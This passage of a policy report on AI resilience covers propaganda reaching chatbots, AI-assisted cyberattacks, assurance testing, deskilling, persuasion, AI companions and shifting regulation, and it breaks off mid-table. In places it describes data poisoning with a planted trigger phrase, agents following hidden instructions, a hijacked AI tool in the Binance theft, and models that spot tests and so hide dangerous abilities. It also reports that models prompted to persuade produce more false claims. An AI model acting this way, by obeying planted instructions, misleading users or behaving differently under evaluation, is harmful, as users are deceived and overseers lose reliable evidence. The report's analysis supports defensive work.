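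The framing of a question can affect the answer, as can its language. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbot answers, and more often when the question was biased in Russia's favour. The British think tank Demos tested models with 50 stories from one sanctioned Russian outlet. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, 16.6% of the answers from five models used the material in ways that could help spread it, while 52% rejected or rebutted it. OpenAI responded that its model in the test was retired and had never been part of ChatGPT. Euronews (2026) describes a growing industry that tries to influence which sources AI systems use, so commercial clients may soon pay for the same techniques.

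Defenders can block known sites, with mixed results. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for one of 34 answers, down from 30. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim didn't clearly change, perhaps because the same stories appear elsewhere. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites from its training text. This protects what the model learns, but a chatbot built on it could still find the articles when it searches the web.

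The poisoning study doesn't establish how much planted articles affect training. Its trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other documents counteract the 250 poisoned ones, whereas a false story about Ukraine appears alongside thousands of accurate ones. The two cases may be more alike in a data void, where there are no accurate stories to counteract the false one.

### AI in the attacker's hands and the victim's

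Attackers also use AI against ordinary software. On 15 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). In the text the FCA published, the three bodies judge that current models already outperform skilled practitioners at cyberattacks, and do so faster and at lower cost. They want boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix more weaknesses faster, control the outside software they use (including open-source code), restrict access, and recover quickly. They also suggest that firms consider automated defences that can keep pace with automated attacks.

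The three bodies say the statement isn't meant to introduce new expectations, and it sets no test for firms to pass. Its steps rely on both resistance and recovery, which is sensible while nobody knows how well either will work. But it covers only the use of AI to attack firms, not attacks that take over a firm's own AI.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

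People in the security industry disagree about how much AI had to do with the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was Binance's own AI tool, since the other steps needed no AI. The thieves may still have used AI for those steps. If Segal is right, limiting what the tool could do would have mattered more than faster patching against AI-equipped attackers, which would have missed the new weakness. A certificate for the tool wouldn't have covered the job interviews.

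### What the assurance tools can show

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people or other models try to make an AI system misbehave. A useful report includes the number of attempts, the testers' time and skill, whether they knew how the defences worked, and how many attempts succeeded. Simply stating that a model was red-teamed provides evidence but no criterion for judging it. A penetration test has a wider scope, since testers try to break into the whole organisation by any agreed route, including through its staff. It can show that an attacker who hijacks an AI agent can reach the payment system, which a test of the model alone would miss. However, a conventional penetration test may ignore the AI unless the contract includes it.

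In January 2026 the telecommunications standards body ETSI announced EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI. It is based on a UK code of practice, and its 13 principles run from design to disposal. Developers should document their data and models, protect the supply chain, test before release and treat major updates as new versions that need testing again. Organisations that run AI systems should prepare recovery plans for attacks aimed at AI, including a way to restore a known good state. An auditor can check all of this. But the standard doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks, so a firm could comply fully even if its agent follows one in 50 hidden instructions. Compliance is therefore better evidence that a firm is organised to respond to attacks than that its model will resist them.

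The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, including many that contain AI, but largely leaves out services used only online. From 11 December 2027, products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, and manufacturers must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Manufacturers may assess their own compliance for most products. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

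If the NCSC is right about hidden instructions, every product whose model reads text from strangers has a known weakness that nobody can fully fix. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions. To comply, a manufacturer of such a product would probably have to argue that its limits on the model contain the weakness well enough that an attacker could not effectively use it.

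Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security, have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Over time, these reports could show which defences fail in practice, something testers can only guess at. But they will not include attacks that nobody notices, and a backdoor or a planted article may leave no sign of a break-in.

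### Why a passed test ages

A test result applies to one version of a system and the attacks of one period. *Software-Defined Defence*, by Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), describes this problem in military equipment, which governments buy over decades while its AI models may change within hours. Banks face a milder version of the problem. DORA requires some firms to undergo simulated attacks, but these may be three years apart, and a firm may replace its model many times in between.

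The threats to an AI system also change when the model doesn't. The Pravda network keeps adding new web addresses, so a list of blocked sites becomes incomplete, and better AI gives attackers abilities that the testers never faced. Publishing a defence may reduce how long it works by showing attackers what to avoid.

Some test results are unreliable from the start. When GDI asked Mistral's model eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to a plain yes. A tester who asked only once could have passed or failed the model by chance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not appear until after release.

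A certificate of resistance should expire when the model, its tools or its sources change, as well as on a set date. A limit enforced outside the model lasts longer, because a new model or a new attack doesn't alter it. It can still fail if someone connects the agent to another system, so an assessor has to recheck the connections.

### What would settle the disagreement

A standards body could publish a defence against hidden instructions, pay independent teams to break it, and record how much effort each successful attack took, both immediately and after six and twelve months. If that effort stayed high as the attackers learned, certificates of resistance would be useful evidence for that kind of attack. If it fell sharply within weeks, as the NCSC's reasoning suggests it might, regulators should stop accepting such certificates as the main evidence.

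Assessors could test containment sooner by giving the attackers full control of the model and measuring what they can steal, change or stop, and how long the organisation takes to recover. The insurer would pass if it lost less than £10,000 and staff resumed handling claims within its impact tolerance. A firm that failed would learn that it had been relying on the model to behave well.

Neither experiment would help much with planted content, because the harm comes from the chatbot's answer itself, and a payment limit cannot stop a user from believing something false. An auditor needs a fixed method for choosing questions that reflect what people ask in each language they use, and needs to apply it every month. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies release aggregated data on how people use chatbots. With that data, an auditor could report separate rates for ordinary, leading and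 obscure questions, and a buyer could judge which type is closest to what its own customers ask.

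## Social resilience: can people cope when AI fails or misleads them?

A false answer from a chatbot does little harm to a user who checks it. Many of the safeguards in other plans also depend on people. If a bank loses its monitoring model, its analysts must still be able to judge a suspicious payment. Where convincing fakes are widespread, voters need to ask where a recording came from.

The main question is whether people keep these abilities as they adopt AI. If they do, a firm can rely on its staff as a fallback, and a government can leave much to the public's judgement. But people may lose skills they no longer practise, believe a chatbot because it is fluent, or come to depend on it for comfort. The safeguard would then weaken while more plans relied on it. Shelby's drill can show whether a firm's staff could cope today, but only studies that follow people over time can show how fast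 they lose the ability and whether AI is the cause.

### Doctors who find fewer growths

The best evidence on skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals record each doctor's detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, which is a more direct measure of skill than most other professions have.

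Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. After it arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool's arrival with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Zhou (2025) summarises the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

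Women made up 62% of patients in the earlier period and 55% in the later one. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the later rate, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured. But they didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which affects how much they find, and it is unclear how some patients entered the comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also questions whether there was a real loss of skill, because the number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't fall, but the colonoscopy study included only about 90 of them, too few to reveal a moderate change.

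A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

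| Detection without AI | Before AI | After exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors, still using AI on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors, AI removed | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors, AI removed | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, but the trial couldn't rule out a fall to about 23% among the experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. That wouldn't help a hospital that relies on its staff as a fallback, because an outage would come while staff are still using AI every day, as the Polish doctors were.

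A third study looked at doctors who were still using AI. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years and found no decline in examinations without AI, while doctors who already detected many adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the tool, and doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to confounding. Budzyń and colleagues also describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

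Hospitals needn't abandon the tool even if the Polish figure is right. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised detection by eight percentage points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. If a clinic's detection rate rises by eight points on the 95% of days when the tool works and falls by six on the other days, it still rises by 7.3 points on average. But during a two-week outage, the clinic's patients would be worse off than before it bought the tool.

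In a letter to the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*) argue that doctors may be redirecting their attention, for example from watching every frame to judging which growths matter. They compare this shift to using a calculator, and consider it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills staff need when the AI is absent or wrong.

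### Giving up sooner

Experiments outside medicine can isolate AI as the cause, though over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a GPT-5 assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone.

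That gap was probably too large. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment instead screened people with a test beforehand, which left 585 participants, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. AI users also skipped slightly more problems, but chance could explain that difference.

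People who mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. People chose how to use the assistant, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The session also lasted about 15 minutes, and the result may reflect irritation at losing the assistant more than a loss of ability.

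A working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After adopting AI, students got higher marks for homework but lower marks in exams taken without it. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them may have contributed. Better design may prevent some of the harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that made people think about how they were using an assistant reduced their requests for answers. They then did about as well unaided as people who had never had AI.

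### How chatbots persuade

People who keep all their skills can still be misled. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Science*, December 2025) measured how far a chatbot can move opinions. The experiments covered 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

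Giving a model personal information about the person added only 0.4 points to the average shift in opinion, while training a model with ten times more computing power added about 1.6. Instructions mattered more. Models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Training for persuasion also worked. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the most promising of several replies, the effect of a small open-weight model rose from about six points to nine, matching that of a far larger commercial model.

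The same methods made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, a conversation contained 22 checkable claims on average, of which six or seven (almost 30%) were false, compared with about one false claim in an average conversation. An AI fact-checker rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professionals on a sample.

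A model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to invent information was no more persuasive, so false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. The number of claims matters more. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. In a separate test, it raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

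Participants in these studies had agreed to hold a conversation, and it is unclear how many people would sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot without being paid. Ordinary use looks more reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which people researched political questions with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. The danger seems to come mainly from models that somebody has set up to persuade.

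### What the EU bans as manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some of these uses. One ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

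An app that used a lonely pensioner's affection to take their savings would probably break both rules. A campaign chatbot that moved voters ten points on rail fares by giving them many facts, some of them wrong, probably wouldn't, even though millions of small shifts could change an election. A regulator would have to prove that the operator had used a deceptive technique, but the errors may be a by-product of asking the chatbot for many facts. The regulator would also have to prove that changing opinions about rail fares had done significant harm.

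### Attachment and withdrawal

Some people also rely on chatbots for company. In the UK AI Security Institute's representative survey of 2,028 UK adults, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Institute also studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. During one outage, users posted more than 30 times as often as usual. Many described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, and some asked other users for support. The posts can't show how common such reactions are, because people who took the outage calmly had little reason to write.

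*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of attachment to AI. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it colder or warmer and more eager for a relationship, then had adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. People initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to four points by the twentieth session. People who talked to the warm versions also felt about six points sadder when conversations ended, and sadness grew fastest in the last week, when all participants were about to lose access to the model. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to mental or social health.

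The effects of using AI companions for a year or more are less certain. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued use for companionship was associated with less human contact and lower well-being, but most of the original group had dropped out and the study did not randomly assign use.

Companies can also cause distress by deliberately changing a product. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 and Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chat. Anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal language rose in the related Reddit forums when the changes began. The increases were generally larger when the change cut people off more from their AI companion. Apart from complete shutdowns, the study included only changes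 that users had already objected to, so ordinary updates probably do less harm. The mix of people posting may also have changed, which could make the average post more anxious without anyone feeling worse.

These users rarely have a fallback. Tennison lists mental-health apps that replace counsellors as one way AI weakens people's resilience, and a patient whose counsellor has been replaced can't go back to that counsellor when the app is down. Character.AI's age limit was a safety measure but distressed some users, so a company can do harm by withdrawing a risky service as well as by keeping it.

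### Lessons, warnings and labels

The usual remedies are media literacy, warnings and labels, and their effects are modest. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (2020), Guess, Lerner and colleagues showed people a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips widened the gap between Americans' trust in mainstream headlines and in false ones by 26.5%, and some of the gain remained several weeks later. In India, a well-educated online group improved by 17.5%, but the gain didn't last, and people in a mostly rural area didn't improve.

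Practice may help people retain the lesson. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) used a game that teaches players the tricks behind false news. The effect lasted at least three months when researchers tested players regularly, but without those tests it was no longer significant after two months. Persuasion can also last. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month.

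Labelling content as AI-generated does little to make a good argument less persuasive, and it makes readers trust true stories less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by AI. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labelled messages changed opinions as much as unlabelled ones did. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that an AI label made readers trust a headline less whether it was true or false. Labelling a headline "false" had three times the effect, but someone has to check the headline first.

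Nearly all these experiments tested headlines or single messages rather than conversations with a chatbot. Training may not be enough to protect people from a confident AI, since Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors who had trained in AI literacy. Slowing the AI's replies might help more, since human debaters did well against a slowed AI, but a hostile operator would ignore any speed limit.

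### What assessors can measure

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule regular sessions with the AI switched off. These sessions would let staff practise their skills and rehearse for an AI failure. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, an auditor would need about 825 examinations from before the tool was introduced and 825 from after. The Polish doctors averaged 76 examinations each across both periods, so an auditor could judge a large hospital but not an individual doctor.

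User studies can show whether a product changes people, as Kirk and colleagues' trial did, but only for the period and version they cover. A company can do an impact assessment earlier. Do and colleagues propose that, before changing an AI companion, it ask how much of the relationship the change would break, how vulnerable the users are, whether they will get clear notice and what help they will have. The answers show who is likely to suffer, but not whether the help will work.

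Complaint records cover only harm that people notice. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of something false has no reason to complain, and a person on benefits may not know that software made the decision about their claim. Appeal outcomes are more useful than the number of complaints. If 50 people appeal against automated decisions and 40 win, an assessor should check the cases of people who never appealed.

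Public participation can help decide which harms matter. In 2026 Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked hundreds of experts how people could stay resilient as AI spreads. One chapter of the replies, *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, contains 41 essays. Antoine Vergne, who organises public consultations, wants citizens to make binding decisions about how organisations use AI, not just comment on it. Fernando Barrio, a law lecturer, argues that people who can't refuse a system's decisions are merely coping with it. These are opinions from people who chose to answer a question that assumed AI would play a much larger role in life, so agreement among them on a remedy isn't evidence that it works.

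An audit needs a criterion, and social effects seldom have one. Colonoscopy is an exception. US doctors have a target detection rate of 35%, which a hospital could apply to examinations done without AI. Nobody has set a comparable minimum for a voter's scepticism or a teenager's friendships. People also disagree about which changes are losses, as the comparison with calculators shows. Many harms also build up across several products. A student may use one chatbot for homework, another for company and a third for news, so an audit of any single provider could find nothing wrong.

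### Longer studies

Researchers could randomly assign some clinics to hold regular sessions without AI and follow all the clinics for two or three years. They would need to measure unaided detection while doctors were still using AI on other days, and record how long each examination took. If detection held up in both groups, hospitals could rely on experienced staff as a fallback without much extra training. If it held up only in the clinics with these sessions, the examination times would help show how much staff time that fallback takes. If it fell in both groups, plans that assume a doctor can take over would need to change.

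Researchers studying AI persuasion should let participants leave whenever they like, expose them to chatbots on both sides of an issue, and measure their opinions months later. This would show whether competing arguments cancel out, as they may in an election.

In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, a warning reduced feelings of loss when an AI conversation ended, especially among the most attached users. Nobody yet knows whether a warning would also help someone who has talked to an AI companion every day for a year. Companies that retire AI companions could test this at little cost by giving a randomly chosen half of their users several extra weeks' notice.

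## Regulatory resilience: which rules keep working as AI and politics change?

Governments can also withdraw a rule at short notice. On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a law repealing the state's 2024 AI Act, 47 days before the Act was due to take effect. The Act will therefore never apply, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. It drops the duty to conduct impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

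After the repeal, companies that had prepared for the old law had to find out how much of their work still counted, and another law firm, Baker Botts, advised them to re-examine their compliance programmes. Tenants rejected by a landlord's software lost an assessment that might have caught the software's mistakes. For an organisation, regulatory resilience is the ability to stay lawful when rules change or conflict. For a regime, meaning a set of rules and the authorities that enforce them, it is the ability to keep protecting people as technology and governments change, and the repeal showed that this regime's resilience was weak.

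### Detailed duties or general ones

Supporters of detailed, AI-specific duties can point to the EU's AI Act, which specifies what the provider of a hiring tool must document, test and place under human oversight before selling it. Evidence therefore exists before the tool rejects anyone. Rejected applicants rarely know that software misjudged them, so rules enforced only after complaints would miss most of these cases. The Act also covers sectors with no strong supervisor of their own. EU legislators can weaken it only by passing another law and publishing their reasons, so citizens can see which protections they have lost.

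The UK's financial regulators take the opposite approach. According to Shelby, the FCA has repeatedly ruled out AI-specific rules because the technology changes within months. It relies on general duties instead. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives accountable for their part of the business. The PRA's expectations on model risk apply to any kind of model a bank uses. None of these duties depends on a definition of AI, so they cover a new kind of model as soon as a bank adopts it. Complete paperwork also does not satisfy the Consumer Duty if a bank's customers still come to harm.

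The disagreement is largely about whether supervisors can recognise a bad outcome in time. Shelby concedes that the UK approach leaves firms to work out what general rules mean for a particular AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. The AI Act shows the drawback of writing details early. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the Council and Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models.

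### The European postponement

The Act's most demanding duties, which cover high-risk systems, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and changed their start dates. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and, for the sandboxes, from FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | New date |
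|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A regulatory sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

Legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because many member states had not set up supervisory authorities and the technical standards were late. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has checked and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system complies. Without such a standard, the provider has to make its own case that its system is "as resilient as possible".

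In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission then extended it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025. A presentation by the Council of the EU gives August 2026, which seems likelier because the presentation also dates the first mature drafts to late 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates for nearly all of the standards, and only one harmonised standard existed by October 2026.

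That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, or how a provider organises its design, testing and record-keeping. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act. The standards that would set thresholds for Article 15's robustness and cybersecurity requirements, whose absence Tamponi and colleagues criticised, are still in development. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next edition (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

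The Act therefore depended on a critical supplier for its standards, and the standards were late. As a fallback, the Commission can write "common specifications" when standards are missing, but the Omnibus lists these among the things that were delayed. A bank whose fallback was also delayed would have to classify its supplier as irreducible.

The delay also has a lasting effect because of a grace period for systems already on the market. A provider that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Postponing the start by 16 months therefore adds 16 months' worth of exempt products and gives providers a reason not to improve them. It also rewards the companies that prepared least, since a provider that met the 2026 deadline paid for work that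 its slower rival could put off. Both may now expect the next deadline to move as well.

This is strong evidence that a detailed regime can fail to start, but weaker evidence that it can't adapt. The same amending law banned "nudification" tools, and the ban took effect less than five months after the law was adopted. The ban also borrows from the general approach. A provider may not sell a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Authorities are to judge those safeguards against the state of the art, so the standard of care rises as the technology improves, without another amendment.

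Other changes loosened the Act permanently. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must only take measures to support it and need not guarantee any particular level. The rule therefore gives little support to plans that rely on staff to take over when a model fails.

The UK's general duties stayed in force throughout the delay. A rejected job applicant in the EU could still rely on laws against discrimination, but would have had to find for themselves the evidence that the postponed duties would have produced.

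### Fifty states and one Congress

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states have written their own. The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opponents of these laws want federal law to preempt, or override, them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

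The Trump administration has since tried other routes, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Neither is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither can override state law.

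Political pressure can change or stop state AI laws without legal force. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on the suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto. Fifty legislatures provide some redundancy, since Colorado's retreat left Connecticut's law intact. A federal statute could override many state laws at once.

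Whether a federal AI law overrides state rules depends on its wording. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on these developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that changes this to "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. The full text of the revision has not appeared, and Democrats take control of both houses in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may still move faster than Congress.

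A company's resilience and the public's conflict here. A uniform national law is easiest for a company to follow. If state laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere, though at some cost, but it can't comply with two rules that contradict each other. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

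If federal law sets only a floor, people keep their state's protection even if that law proves weak or a later Congress repeals it. Fiefia objected to another proposal, a three-year freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, told the same panel that courts can already resolve direct contradictions under ordinary preemption. If so, companies under a floor would face differences between laws that are expensive but not impossible to comply with. The cost would fall hardest on small firms, some of which might leave the stricter states.

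### Promises that companies can take back

Companies can change a voluntary commitment faster than a legislature can change a law. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to pause if a model crossed a set threshold and the company couldn't put the safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

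Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, and tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly. And a company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it describes as non-binding, and it grades its own performance against them. It also publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

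The change removed less than it seemed to. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing safeguards, and that a footnote in the old policy already let it relax those safeguards if competitors did not match them. They think honesty about limits is better than a promise nobody would keep, although they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. Still, a promise to pause is easy to keep until a dangerous model is close and rivals are racing, which is when the public needs it, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as those conditions approached.

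Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy by 26 May, so anyone auditing the company for that spring would first have to work out which version applied. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most risk management in the industry is still voluntary.

Some practices that Anthropic adopted voluntarily are now harder to withdraw because legislators copied them. The company notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act now call for developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Voluntary commitments may be most useful as trials of what a law could require. But requiring developers to publish a framework protects people only as far as the framework's contents do.

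### Evidence that more than one regime accepts

An organisation facing these changes wants evidence that stays useful. Some firms seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, which the organisation must run as a repeating cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. The auditor checks that the organisation tests its models but need not repeat the tests. The organisation defines the certificate's scope, so a bank could hold a valid certificate that leaves out its credit model.

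An organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has to keep track of outside requirements, so an auditor can ask when its staff noticed Colorado's repeal and what they changed. The answers are direct evidence of the organisation's regulatory resilience. However, certification gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the body that issues it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. National accreditation bodies such as UKAS can check certifiers against it. This should make it harder to sell certificates after a cursory audit, though the standard covers the auditor's competence, not the safety of any AI system.

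In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. The authority supervises the work and issues a report, which the company can later use as evidence of compliance. Officials see new technology before they have to regulate it, so sandboxes could help the regulatory regime adapt as well as the company. The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office run an EU-wide sandbox with priority for smaller companies. But companies volunteer for sandboxes, and good behaviour in a supervised trial is weak evidence about a product with thousands of unsupervised users.

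Shelby argues that a single register of AI systems could serve several regulatory regimes at once. Suppose a Dutch bank buys credit-scoring software that runs on another company's model in a third company's cloud. The table follows the software's register entry through the AI Act and DORA, the EU's operational-resilience law for finance.

| Entry in the inventory | Use under DORA | Use under the AI Act |
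|---|---|---|
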